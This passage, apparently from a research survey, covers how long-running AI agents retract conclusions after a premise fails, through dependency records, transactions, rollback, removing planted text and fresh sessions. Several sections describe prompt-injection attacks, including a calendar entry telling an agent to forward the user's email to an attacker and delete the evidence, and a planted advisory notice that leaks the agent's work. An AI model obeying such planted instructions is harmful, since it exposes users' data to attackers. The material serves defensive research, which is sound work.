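A model can revise only the conclusions in its context window. People who hold the second practical view argue that a long-running agent rarely has a conclusion and the news that its premise has failed in context together. When the agent reaches the conclusion, the premises are in context because it has just read them. When a premise fails, perhaps weeks later, the conclusion is somewhere in the memory store, and the message about the failure doesn't mention it. They argue that the agent should therefore record what each conclusion rests on when it reaches it, and that ordinary software should follow these records when a premise fails. Wang and colleagues, who described the case of the revoked signing key, write that "derivation is local even when invalidation is not". The idea goes back to Doyle and de Kleer.

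### The locality argument

An agent with a large memory store reads only the few records that its software retrieves for each request. Suppose a user asks the agent to publish a library, and the retrieved records include one showing that the library passed verification. The request doesn't mention the library's signing key, so the software may well retrieve the same records whether or not the store also contains a record that the key has been revoked.

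The model then reads the same text whether or not the key has been revoked, so it makes the same decision, or chooses between decisions with the same probabilities. But it should publish the library unless the key has been revoked. To be right in both cases, the agent has to verify the library again, which the memory was meant to avoid. A more capable model would not help, because the text doesn't show whether the key has been revoked. A larger window helps only until the chain of dependencies or the store outgrows it. Something outside the window has to change either the verdict the model reads or the records that come with it.

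This reasoning is sound, but it covers only cases where the context window contains nothing about the failed premise. At turn 40, the library agent still has the scan report, the approval and the Friday date in its window, so a good enough model could handle the whole retraction. The argument applies once compaction or a new session has removed part of the chain.

Wang and colleagues counted both kinds of case in an agent with a plain memory of facts. When the window held nothing about the failed premise, the agent published 645 of the 657 failing items that it decided on without a check. It published 199 of 318 when the window held a record about the failed premise. Those 199 were failures of reasoning, and a model that reasoned might catch many of them; the model tested, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, had its reasoning mode switched off. On the other 657, the agent could only have done better by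 checking more or by holding back sound items as well.

### How Tether works

Tether, the system that Wang and colleagues propose, is a memory of facts with one extra field.

1. Each record is one plain sentence about one subject. A fact record holds something a conversation stated, such as which key signs a service. A check record holds the verdict that a verification tool returned for one exact version of an object: true, false or null, which means "not established". Tether adds a field called "derived_from" to check records, listing the exact versions that the verdict rests on.
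2. After each session, a model reads the transcript and about ten retrieved records, then adds, updates or removes records. One extra paragraph in its instructions tells it to fill in the new field from relations stated in that material. It may record a pass only if the tool returned one.
3. When a request arrives, ordinary code follows the derived_from lists through the whole store. A version counts as bad if its own verdict is false or null, or if the store mentions a higher version of the same object. If a passing verdict rests on a bad version, directly or through other versions, the code shows it to the agent as null.
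4. The agent sees that the verdict is not established and runs the check. It never sees the dependency records.

In the revoked key case, the model that writes the memory changes the key's verdict to false when the user mentions the advisory. Six sessions later, the code follows the links from the library to the model it uses and then to the key. It shows the library's verdict as null, so the agent checks the library and holds it back.

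Tether recomputes these nulls at every request instead of storing them, so a verdict returns once all its support is sound again. When the researchers stored the nulls, the agent published 2.0% of the objects that had a failure further up the chain, compared with 0.3% for Tether. With stored nulls, the model updating the memory had to work from values that no conversation had stated, and it left more failed objects marked as passing.

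The code applies a strict rule. If a version *v* rests on versions *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ, then

pass(*v*) = own(*v*) ∧ pass(*u*₁) ∧ … ∧ pass(*u*ₙ),

where own(*v*) means that nothing is wrong with *v* itself. This suits signing keys, since one revoked key is enough to fail a library. It leaves no room for alternative support. Tether also attaches dependencies only to verdicts from the verification tool, so in the library example it would not withdraw the Friday date, which the agent worked out for itself.

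### What FALLOUT measured

Wang and colleagues tested Tether on FALLOUT, a program that generates long simulated histories in which objects depend on each other and some later fail. A second model, which is not given the hypothesis, writes the user's messages. Dependencies appear in pasted build logs, and failures appear in advisories, sometimes as an aside in a message about something else. Each failure comes at least five sessions after the verdicts it undermines. All the memory systems work from the same recorded conversations. The main dataset has 60 simulated worlds covering software, research and manufacturing, with 720 requests that each ask to publish three to five objects.

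The table shows results for gpt-6-luna when instructed to reuse whatever memory had established. Mem0 extracts facts from conversations, A-Mem links notes to each other, and Graphiti builds a graph of dated facts. "Flush everything" withdraws every earlier verdict whenever any failure is found.

| Memory | Failing objects published when the failure was further up the chain | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
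| None (check everything) | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Flush everything | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

With plain facts, the error rate rose from 55% for objects one step from the failure to 71% for those three or more steps away. Tether nearly eliminated these errors and used 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. Flushing everything was just as safe, so knowing which verdict rests on what only reduced the number of checks. The agent ran 0.15 checks per object unaffected by any failure with Tether, and 0.99 after a flush. The gap would probably be wider in real use, where failures keep occurring and a flush would leave almost nothing to reuse.

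A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe because the agent checked most objects rather than relying on them. On a smaller dataset, when told to rely on memory, the agent published 37% of the failing objects with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti, compared with 12% with Tether.

Tether also unnecessarily withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts on objects that still passed, always because the store mentioned a higher version of something they rested on. A successful new check doesn't clear this trigger, so the agent repeats the check at each request. Writing the dependency records used 21% more tokens than writing plain facts. The researchers estimate that Tether uses fewer tokens than checking everything once a check takes more than about 5,400 tokens.

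### A dependency map for conversations

Tether handles verdicts from a tool, but many of an agent's conclusions are claims and decisions made in conversation. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a map of these claims and decisions. A language model, the Interpreter, translates each utterance into one or more of eight operations, and a symbolic engine applies them to the map. The utterances below show how this could work in the library example.

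| Operation | Example | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | "The scan report shows a pass." | Adds an active record with no supports |
| Hypothesize | "So the service may use the library." | Adds an active record and lists its supports |
| Support | "The policy allows it too." | Adds a support to an existing record |
| Undermine | "The report's header names another package." | Marks a record as weakened |
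| Revise | "That scan covered a different library." | Marks a record as abandoned |
| Resolve | "Agreed, we ship on Friday." | Marks a record as resolved |
| Expand awareness | "There are two libraries with similar names." | Adds a possibility nobody had considered |
| Question | "Has anyone scanned ours?" | Lists an open question |

Before the agent says something new, the engine finds the record of the same claim, then visits every record it rests on, directly or indirectly. The claim is "grounded" only if every record in this search is active or resolved. The engine follows the same links in reverse to find everything that rests on a withdrawn premise. Both searches take time proportional to the size of the map and need no language model.

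In one worked example, a team is choosing software for a shared document editor. The team leader picks the Yjs library, partly on the assumption that nobody has confirmed plans for long-running documents. When those plans are confirmed a week later, the engine flags the Yjs decision for review and leaves alone the decisions that the team made for other reasons.

The check requires every listed support to stand, so adding a support oddly makes a conclusion easier to lose. Suppose the agent concludes from the scan report that the library is maintained, then adds the release page as a further support. Withdrawing either source now makes the conclusion ungrounded. The Interpreter could avoid this by entering the conclusion twice, once for each source, but the design includes no instruction to do so.

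He and colleagues first tested the system with correct updates supplied by the benchmarks. *ReviseQA* edits each scenario seven times by adding and removing premises. In MemAB-FC, models read a stream of up to 18,332 facts, more than a third of which are replaced by later ones, and then answer questions about the current values. The table gives the percentage of scenarios or questions the models got right.

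| Test | Model | Reading the text | Retrieving similar facts | Using the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReviseQA*, first two edits | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7 | 35.6 | 54.4 |
| | GPT-4o | 47.6 | 50.8 | 62.8 |
| *ReviseQA*, all seven edits | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 | 14.9 | 20.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 16.1 | 24.2 | 34.8 |
| MemAB-FC, one fact needed | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 46.3 | 97.5 |
| | GPT-4o | 40.0 (shortest stream only) | 95.0 | 97.8 |
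| MemAB-FC, several facts needed | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5 | 4.0 | 64.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 6.0 (shortest stream only) | 13.0 | 73.8 |

In a later test, GPT-4o extracted every update from the raw text. Accuracy differed from the first test by at most 2.3 percentage points on *ReviseQA* and, for the three models tested, by at most 1.5 points on the two shorter MemAB-FC streams.

These scores don't all measure withdrawal. A control on MemAB-FC used ordinary retrieval but searched only current facts. On questions that needed several facts, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 6.5% to 22.8%, while following links between facts raised it to 71.5%. Most of that gain therefore came from finding the right facts rather than removing old ones. On questions that needed one fact, removing old ones accounted for the whole gain.

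A test closer to the library problem used 64 scenarios with known dependencies. The system had to list every step that rested on a withdrawn one. Following the links all the way gave the exact list in all 64 scenarios, while looking only one step ahead did so in 13. But GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it read the relevant chain as text, and 61 when it read the full 51,000-token record. Since even an old model could follow dependencies once they were written down, the test supports recording them but gives less reason to insist that software trace them.

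### Holding back actions that cannot be undone

Neither system can recall an email. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, argue that memory systems go wrong by treating everything an agent writes down as ready to act on. MemTX borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where a change stays provisional until the system commits it. An agent first stages a belief as tentative. To commit it, MemTX runs four checks:

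- Evidence: the agent's stated confidence is at least 0.6, or the source has an authority score of at least 0.9.
- Validity: the belief applies at the current time.
- Conflict: no competing value takes priority. A write that arrives after a newer value loses, whatever its source. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user. This check also stops the agent from moving private information into shared memory.
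- Dependencies: nothing the belief rests on, directly or indirectly, is awaiting withdrawal.

Before any irreversible tool call, such as a refund or an outgoing email, MemTX checks for tentative beliefs, including the agent's own, that nobody has committed or dropped. If it finds one, it blocks the call and gives the reason. In transactions marked as having outside effects, it also requires at least one belief with the highest status, "action-safe".

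When the agent revokes a belief, MemTX follows the recorded links forward from it. It revokes any beliefs it reaches and quarantines summaries and profiles until the agent rebuilds them from sound sources. It logs that the agent must undo any reversible actions, and it logs irreversible ones as "leaked".

In the library example, the agent stages the scan result at turn 4. The scanner is a trusted source and nothing contradicts it, so the result passes all four checks. The agent later commits the approval and the Friday date, listing what each rests on. If it tries to send the email at turn 20 while the date is still tentative, MemTX blocks the email, but it goes out once the agent commits the date and tries again. None of the checks catch the mistake, because they don't compare the scan report with the library in use.

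At turn 40, the agent has to understand the user's message and revoke the right record. MemTX does the rest:

| Record | Type | What MemTX does | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library passed its scan | Belief | Revokes it | Withdraw |
| The service may use the library | Belief | Revokes it | Withdraw |
| The service can ship on Friday | Belief | Revokes it | Withdraw |
| "Library cleared, release Friday" | Summary | Quarantines it | Rewrite |
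| The email to customers | Irreversible action | Logs it as leaked | Send a correction |
| The library is actively maintained | Belief resting on the scan and the release page | Revokes it | Keep |

The last row shows over-withdrawal. MemTX revokes every belief that lists the scan as a source, even if another source is enough to support it. The agent can commit the conclusion again using the release page alone, but this doesn't happen automatically. Revocation is also permanent. If the right library passes a scan at turn 45, the agent must create a new approval, whereas Doyle's system would restore the Friday date automatically once the approval had a new justification.

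Li and colleagues built a suite of 90 cases, with 60 traps and 30 ordinary tasks that a system fails if it blocks everything. A harder suite of 56 cases combines several kinds of corruption. They compared MemTX with eight alternatives: their own versions of five published systems, and three variants that each use one feature of MemTX. The table shows the percentage of cases each model handled correctly.

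| Model | 90 cases, MemTX | 90 cases, best alternative | 56 harder cases, MemTX | 56 harder cases, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6 | 82.2 | 87.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1 | 67.8 | 51.8 | 44.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4 | 83.3 | 89.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2 | 81.1 | 91.1 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 92.9 | 76.8 |

In a separate test of 24 refund tasks, agents using MemTX never took an irreversible action based on a wrong value, while agents using the alternatives did so in 12.5 to 50% of tasks. Removing forward repair from MemTX lowered its score on the 90 cases by about 11 points.

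The researchers designed the suites around the failures that MemTX addresses, so a lead over systems without its features is unsurprising. The model runs in the main results did not use the requirement for an action-safe belief. In later runs that did, the requirement made little difference once the store held enough established beliefs. The requirement is also weak, because any action-safe belief satisfies it, even one unrelated to the action.

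### When the records are wrong

One objection is that the language model writing the dependency records will make mistakes. A missing link is worse than no system if it leads the agent to trust a verdict it would otherwise have checked. Each of these projects has evidence on how often this happens.

In the main FALLOUT tests, users stated each dependency in the same message that asked for verification, and Tether recorded 99.8% of the links. Wang and colleagues then put dependencies and verdicts in separate sessions:

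| When the user stated the dependency | Links recorded | Failing objects published when the failure was further up the chain |
|---|---|---|
| With the verdict | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% |

Almost all the unsafe publications came from missing links. The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects when the chain was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. The locality argument explains part of this, because the model that writes the records also has a limited window. When the dependency came first, the model recorded all 274 links whose statements were in its window and none of the 52 whose statements were outside it. When the dependency came later, the model often failed to update the old verdict even when that verdict was in its window. Supplying the correct links cut unsafe publications on this dataset from 9.1% to 0.2%.

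Missing and false links cause very different problems. When the researchers deleted 10% of the links at random, the agent published 10.5% of the failing objects further down the chain. When they added false links, up to a fifth as many as the real ones, it published no additional failing objects but ran up to twice as many checks on unaffected ones. A developer should therefore tell the model to record a link when in doubt, at least where a check requires few resources.

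The choice of model also matters. The rate was 0.6% when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote the records and made the decisions, and 30% when Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did. About half of the Qwen model's errors came from missing links. The rest came from failures it never recorded, mostly because the user had mentioned them in passing.

A replay of 24 real security advisories for the Go programming language showed the same weakness. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, the agent published none of the dependent objects with Tether and 62% with a memory of plain facts. When the user only mentioned the advisory, the agent published two thirds of them with either memory. In those cases gpt-6-luna usually didn't mark the affected versions as failed, and dependency records can't help unless the failure is recorded. Wang and colleagues themselves advise an agent that must avoid even one unsafe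 publication to check everything if its links may be incomplete.

The results in *Grounded Continuation* are stronger when changes are stated explicitly. In *ReviseQA*, where the edits are explicit, GPT-4o recorded a removal for 4,355 of the 4,361 edits that withdrew a relevant premise. In a scripted discussion between three engineers, Claude Sonnet 4 chose exactly the right operations for only 54% of turns when it had full definitions, and 63% when it could also see the current map. At the four turns where the argument changed direction, its accuracy was only 30% even with the map. On questions affected by a revised premise in BEAM, a set of long, open conversations, the system scored 0.249, compared with 0.202 for ordinary retrieval, a much smaller gain than on the tests with explicit updates.

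MemTX relies on the agent to declare what each belief rests on. In one group of the harder cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every model failed all of these cases with every method. Li and colleagues trace this partly to GPT-5.5 copying the text without naming its source, so MemTX had nothing to inspect. In another group, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated value, but the agent tried again. The new transaction began after the correct value had arrived, so the outdated value no longer counted as late. MemTX could then accept it if its source had more authority.

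One response is to reconstruct the links from the history and test each one. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called StateGraph. For each possible link, a model judges whether the conclusion would still hold if the premise were no longer valid. The system withdraws a conclusion only if it needed the premise and nothing else supports it. On 50 cases written by the researchers, using DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the links scored only 61.7% on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and false items. The list of conclusions to withdraw scored 79.5%, partly because a wrong link affects that list only if it changes a conclusion's status. A model that read the full history without a graph scored 46.7%. Skipping the test of each link raised over-withdrawal from 5.2% to 19.0%. However, the same model proposes and judges the links,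 so it may repeat its own mistakes.

An agent that records dependencies can also miss a premise that has failed without anyone saying so, for example when a change of destination makes an old train recommendation useless. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of MemTX on cases like this. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B it scored 30.0%, barely above the 28.3% of a plain memory, and with Gemini-3-flash it scored 62.3%, below the plain memory's 70.3%. TRACE, which asks a model whether each later event undermines an old record, scored 52.3% and 88.8% respectively. In a smaller test with the Qwen model, CUPMem, which has a model update the stored state as new information arrives, scored 80.6% against 58.9% for TRACE, but used about four times as many tokens.

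## The view that a corrupted history should be discarded

Dependency records protect an agent only if they are complete, which is hard to ensure in a long history because a premise may also have shaped reasoning that the agent never stated as a conclusion. The third practical view is that nobody can list every trace of a bad premise, so it is safer to return the agent to a clean state and redo the work. The agent then needs to know only when its history was last clean, because everything after that point is discarded, whether or not anyone recorded what it depended on.

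Restoring the outside world without also correcting the agent's history can make things worse. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages cloud servers. During a brief network fault, the agent wrongly concludes that a database has crashed, shuts it down and notes that it is moving traffic elsewhere. If an operator restores the database but leaves the agent's notes alone, the agent reads that the database has crashed and shuts it down again.

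Developers can discard a corrupted history by rolling the agent back to a checkpoint, cutting out the bad text and having the model redo what followed, or starting a fresh session with checked material. A milder remedy is to query the environment again, so that a new observation supersedes the old one, which stays in the history.

### Rollback to a checkpoint

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ElephantAgent*, added rollback to DeepSeek Harness, the software around a coding agent. Their procedure has four steps:

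1. After each user request, the software saves a snapshot of the agent's tool descriptions, instructions, transcript and protected notes. It stores a fingerprint of the snapshot on separate secure hardware, so an attacker who controls the agent's machine can't alter the history unnoticed.
2. When the user suspects corruption, an auditor reads the saved history and names the first step at which unwanted content entered.
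3. The software restores the latest snapshot from before that step and checks it against the stored fingerprint.
4. It closes the old history so that nobody can resume the corrupted state, and the agent continues from the restored one.

The researchers ran ten recovery trials with an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had to read a software package's release advisory before reporting on a piece of code. An attacker had added a notice to the advisory to get the agent to include its current work in its next request. Each session had five recorded steps. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, correctly identified step 3 as the point of entry in all ten sessions, and ElephantAgent restored step 2 each time. Recovery took a median of 1.8 seconds. Without ElephantAgent, the notice stayed in the agent's history in all ten trials. The auditor raised no alarm in ten clean sessions.

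These sessions were short, and the auditor had been told to look for this kind of planted instruction. The same audit would probably have missed a passing scan report for the wrong library, because such a report contains no instruction.

In the library example, the user names the faulty report, so the software can restore turn 3. This removes the approval and the Friday date without needing a record that links them to the scan. It also removes the release page from turn 6 and the test results, which were sound. Until the agent reads the page again, it has no grounds for believing that the library is actively maintained. The software has to copy the user's message at turn 40 into the restored history, because without it the agent would probably request the same scan of the wrong library. The email has still been sent, but the agent no longer has any record of it.

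*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three situations. If the agent has only read things and the error was a one-off, rollback is enough. If the source of the error is still there, such as a poisoned email that the agent will open again, the restored agent also needs a warning. If the agent has changed something in the outside world, resetting its history won't undo the change, and the paper's system hands the case to a person.

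The system starts from a step that a separate detector has flagged. A recovery model works backwards from there, judging whether each step served the task, until it reaches a run of steps that did. If the agent changed nothing after going off course, the system rolls it back. El Hamraoui and colleagues tested this on 40 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps such as email and payments, after planting an instruction that diverted the agent. The table shows the percentage of task goals the agent met. The small recovery model is Granite 3.3 2B, which the researchers trained for the job, and the large one is the same model as the agent.

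| Source of the error | Agent | No planted instruction | No recovery | Small recovery model | Large recovery model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone after rollback | GPT-4o | 35.3 | 0 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Still there | GPT-4o | 42.5 | 0 | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| Still there | GPT-4o-mini | 20.0 | 0 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

With GPT-4o, rollback restored most of the lost performance. The 45.0% is higher than the result without any attack, which the researchers attribute to chance in a small sample. GPT-4o-mini recovered less because it often failed to use the warning after the rollback, especially on harder tasks. Rollback with a warning therefore still depends on the model's ability to act on a correction, even though it removes the model's own mistaken conclusions from the context.

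### Cutting out the bad text

Rollback discards good evidence along with bad. A narrower method deletes only the planted text and has the model redo the next step from what remains.

To do this, the software first has to find the text. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits a document into segments wherever the meaning shifts sharply from one word to the next. It then runs a detector on progressively longer stretches of the document and removes the segment that first makes a stretch look contaminated, repeating this until the detector finds nothing more. Planted data usually follows a planted instruction, so the method also checks the segments after each such instruction and removes those that lower the probability a language model assigns to the rest of the document.

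The researchers tested whether GPT-4o could do its original task with the cleaned text. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which simulated tools return text with planted instructions. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed successfully.

| Tasks | No attack | Under attack | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 81 | 80 | 81 |
| Travel | 65 | 37 | 63 |
| Slack messages | 90 | 62 | 71 |
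| Office work | 68 | 30 | 63 |

Recovery was weakest on the Slack tasks, where PromptLocate found only 73% of the planted text. On seven other tasks, including spam detection and summarising, performance returned to 85–100% of its level without an attack.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, clean the text while the agent is working. Whenever a tool returns something, their software saves the agent's state and has the model plan its next action without carrying it out. It also replaces the user's request with a probe that asks the model to quote any words in the tool's text meant to direct the agent. The software deletes the quoted words and runs the model again, both with the user's request and with the probe. If the agent drops its planned action under the same user request once those words are gone, the action depended on them. The software then removes the words from the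 real history and has the model plan again, without rolling back earlier steps.

In one test case, a user asked for help scheduling a lunch. A calendar entry contained an instruction to read the user's unread email, forward it to an attacker and delete the evidence. The agent looked up a contact and created the event as requested, then proposed to read the email. AgentSentry removed the instruction, and the agent finished without accessing the email.

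The agent completed far more work when it continued after the repair. On 560 attacked office tasks, Qwen3-Max completed 92.3% with AgentSentry, but only 55.4% when the researchers kept the detector and stopped the task at every alarm. No attack succeeded in either version. This comparison shows that repairing is better than giving up, but not that it is better than rolling back, which the researchers did not test. The protection roughly doubled the running time, from 26 to 50 seconds per attacked task.

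AgentSentry and PromptLocate both depend on planted text looking like an instruction. Two of 19 attacks designed to defeat AgentSentry succeeded, and both presented a false recipient as ordinary data. Jia and colleagues expect PromptLocate to fail on planted misinformation, such as an invented complaint in a book review. The report on the wrong library also looks like ordinary data, so the user would have to point it out.

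Even then, removing the report at turn 40 would leave the approval and the Friday date in the history. AgentSentry works best when it can remove planted text before the agent builds on it. In a separate test with 3 to 24 documents per task, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and the protection weakened as the gap between the planted text and its effect grew. For an old premise, the model has to redo every conclusion it has reached since the premise arrived, so it must either roll back or identify which conclusions to redo.

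### A fresh session

An agent can also hand its work to a new session that has none of the old conversation. For the library release, the new session might receive the company's policy, the release page, the test results and the user's message, but not the scan report, the approval or any summary written since.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested a related idea with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 pieces (Python functions, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were then deliberately inserted into each. The model reviewed each piece in four ways: once in the session that produced it, twice in that session, in a fresh session with only the finished work, and in a fresh session with both the work and the original request.

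| Review | Share of reported errors that were real (%) | Share of real errors found (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, once | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with the request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, twice | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the old session (p = 0.004), but its advantage over one review there was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The first version of Song's paper reported an advantage over all three alternatives, but this broader advantage lost statistical significance after Song excluded one run whose records could not be verified. Language is also a confound, because the model wrote its reviews in English in the fresh sessions and in Korean in the old ones.

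This is weak support for starting afresh. A fresh session avoids the old conversation, but it accepts the material it receives unless something looks wrong. When a fresh session reviewed the draft of Song's own paper, it found 15 errors but missed invented or incorrect author names in seven of the 15 references, which another session found later. If the library agent's handover note contains "library cleared", a new session has even less chance of catching the mistake, because it can't see the scan report.

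### A new query to the environment

Sometimes the agent can check again. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether this helps, using Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At one point in each task, they showed the agent an observation from two actions earlier instead of the current one. They then ran two continuations from the same state. In one, the agent carried on. In the other, it looked around again and received the current observation, which the researchers call a refresh. Comparing the two showed whether the refresh had turned a failure into a success or a success into a failure.

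Over 106 tasks, refreshing after an outdated observation rescued 17 runs and ruined 10. When the observation was correct, refreshing rescued 2 runs and ruined 6. The net effects were a gain of 6.6 percentage points and a loss of 3.8, both small enough to be due to chance. These averages don't show that refreshing often does harm even when it is useful overall. In a second set of 100 tasks, refreshing produced a net gain of 4 points after an outdated observation and no net change after a correct one.

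The researchers also compared refreshing with replanning, where the agent reconsiders its next actions using only its existing context. In a third version, the agent looked around but was not shown what it found. The table shows the net change in successful runs out of 67.

| Intervention | Correct observation, intervention at once | Outdated observation, intervention four actions later |
|---|---|---|
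| Refresh | −6 | +9 |
| Refresh with the result hidden | −4 | +7 |
| Replanning | −10 | +1 |

Replanning did the most harm in runs without an error and barely helped in runs with one. This counts against relying on the model to reconsider whenever there might be an error. The refresh didn't work mainly by supplying better information. Of the ten runs it rescued after an outdated observation, eight also succeeded when the researchers hid the result. The extra action alone may have changed the course of some runs that would otherwise have failed.

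Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a small predictor to decide when to refresh. Across 300 test runs, it raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and harming 2, and it never intervened in the 75 runs where the observation was correct. Long-running agents should likewise require some evidence of a fault before attempting recovery.

The library agent has such evidence in the user's message, and scanning the right library is clearly worthwhile. But a new scan only shows whether the library passes. If the library fails, the approval, the Friday date and the promise to customers are still in the history, and the agent has to withdraw them.

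### Redoing only the affected work

Computer security researchers faced the same choice between losing good work and leaving traces of an attack. In *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010), Kim, Wang and colleagues presented Retro, which repairs a computer after a break-in. Retro records which programs read and changed which files. Once an administrator identifies the attacker's action, Retro undoes its direct effects and reruns the legitimate programs that those effects influenced, skipping any whose inputs the repair has not meaningfully changed. Chandra, Kim and colleagues extended the approach to websites with Warp, described in *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (2011). Warp restores the affected parts of a database to an earlier version and replays the legitimate requests that followed.

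An agent could do something similar by returning to turn 3 and replaying the rest without the scan report. If it again asks for the release page, the software can return the saved copy. At turn 9, the agent would find that it has no valid scan and would not approve the library.

The method saves less work for a language model than for an ordinary computer. A program usually reads a few files, but a model reads its whole context window each time it produces output. After turn 4, the scan report was an input to everything the agent wrote. A strict record would mark all of it as affected, and the agent would have to redo as much reasoning as after a full rollback. To redo less, the software needs a record of which inputs influenced each output, and that record may omit some of them.

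He and Yu accept this dependence on records and propose a compromise. Their system removes a faulty premise and everything derived from it, then asks a model to re-derive any removed conclusion that also had a valid source. In the library example, the model would restore "actively maintained" because the release page supports it. The approval also had a valid source, the company's policy, but the model should find that the policy alone is not enough. This avoids withdrawing too much, as MemTX does, if the links are complete and the model judges the remaining support correctly. He and Yu have tested the design only in a preliminary simulation.

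### Lost work and unknown starting points

The most obvious drawback of discarding history is repeated work. In the FALLOUT tests, withdrawing every earlier verdict took about a third more checks than following dependency records. That extra work is reasonable when a mistake could do serious damage. Discarding history is a bigger problem if the agent can't repeat a step, for example because a web page has changed or the user who answered a question has left. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that rollback discards legitimate updates and leave it to the user to reapply them.

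An older state can also contain errors that the agent has since corrected. Jin and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack. A company's notes had approved an outside code-review service, and a later version barred it from receiving confidential code. When the researchers restored the older notes, an unprotected agent sent confidential code to the barred service in all ten trials. The old notes contained nothing malicious, so a rollback could do the same damage without an attacker. The software therefore has to carry forward every retraction notice that arrived after the checkpoint, including those about other premises.

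Rollback also depends on choosing the right checkpoint. Restoring turn 8 would leave the scan report in place. Going back further is safer but loses more work. Jin and colleagues warn that corruption may have entered long before anyone noticed, and recommend regular audits. When a user names the faulty premise, as at turn 40, the software can search the saved history for its first appearance. Someone has to diagnose the fault first if the only sign is that the agent is behaving oddly. El Hamraoui and colleagues' system relies on a separate detector for its starting point.

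Summaries make the search harder. If the agent compacted its history at turn 15, a checkpoint from turn 16 might contain "library cleared" but no scan report. A sliding window, which drops the oldest turns, can also remove the report and leave the conclusion. The remedy is to keep the snapshots from before each compaction and to write handover notes from original sources rather than earlier summaries. For short tasks, the snapshots need not take much storage. In ElephantAgent's hardest coding task, they took about 1.3 megabytes in total. A memory store outside the snapshot needs its own rollback, or the agent may load the old conclusion again.

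### Actions that remain done

Restoring a checkpoint cannot unsend the email. Because the library agent had already acted on the outside world, El Hamraoui and colleagues' system would give a person a report of what had happened instead of rolling the agent back. That is cautious, but an agent that sends messages or edits files all day would need a person for almost every recovery.

Rolling an agent back without a record of such actions can lead it to contradict them. An agent restored to turn 3 has no record that it promised customers a Friday release. If the right library passes its scan, the agent may send a second announcement with another date and not mention the first. Jin and colleagues point out a related problem, that an agent repeating a request interrupted by a crash may carry out the same action twice. The usual protection is to attach a unique label to each action so the receiving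 service can recognise a repeat. This prevents exact duplicates but wouldn't stop a second announcement with a different date.

MemTX's checks would not have held back the original email. Retro handles effects outside the computer with compensating actions, and the library agent needs one here. The software should therefore keep a log of outside actions that survives every rollback. The restored agent can then use the entry for turn 20 and the user's message to send customers a correction.

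## Whether agents notice that an earlier turn was wrong

At turn 40 of the library example, the user tells the agent which scan was wrong. Dependency records and rollback both need someone to identify the false premise like this. Supporters of the first practical view hope the model can find it unaided by comparing the report with what it reads later. If models rarely manage this, every approach needs an outside check, and the differences between the approaches matter only after that check has detected a problem.

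Experiments on this question measure whether an agent notices an error, whether it says so, and whether it changes its answer or plan as a result. Researchers can read the last two from a transcript but have to infer the first. Reporting the error has its own practical importance, because a user or a record-keeping program can respond only to what the agent writes down.

### Right answers without acknowledgement

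*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* starts from runs in which an agent correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers altered one tool result that the answer depended on, in one of six ways, and let the agent continue with working tools. They produced 3,175 altered runs with three models.

Agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. In 54.8% of the judged runs, they did so without acknowledging that earlier evidence was wrong, and in about a third they also acknowledged the error. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71 to 78%. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but usually did not notice when fluently written evidence was wrong.

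Whether a silent recovery counts as withdrawal depends on how the agent got the answer. The agent may have distrusted the altered result, or found the correct fact in a later search and used that instead. Both count as withdrawal, at least for that one answer, because an agent can withdraw a premise without announcing it. But the agent may also have remembered the answer from training, which is quite possible with questions about Wikipedia. In that case, it may never have relied on the altered result.

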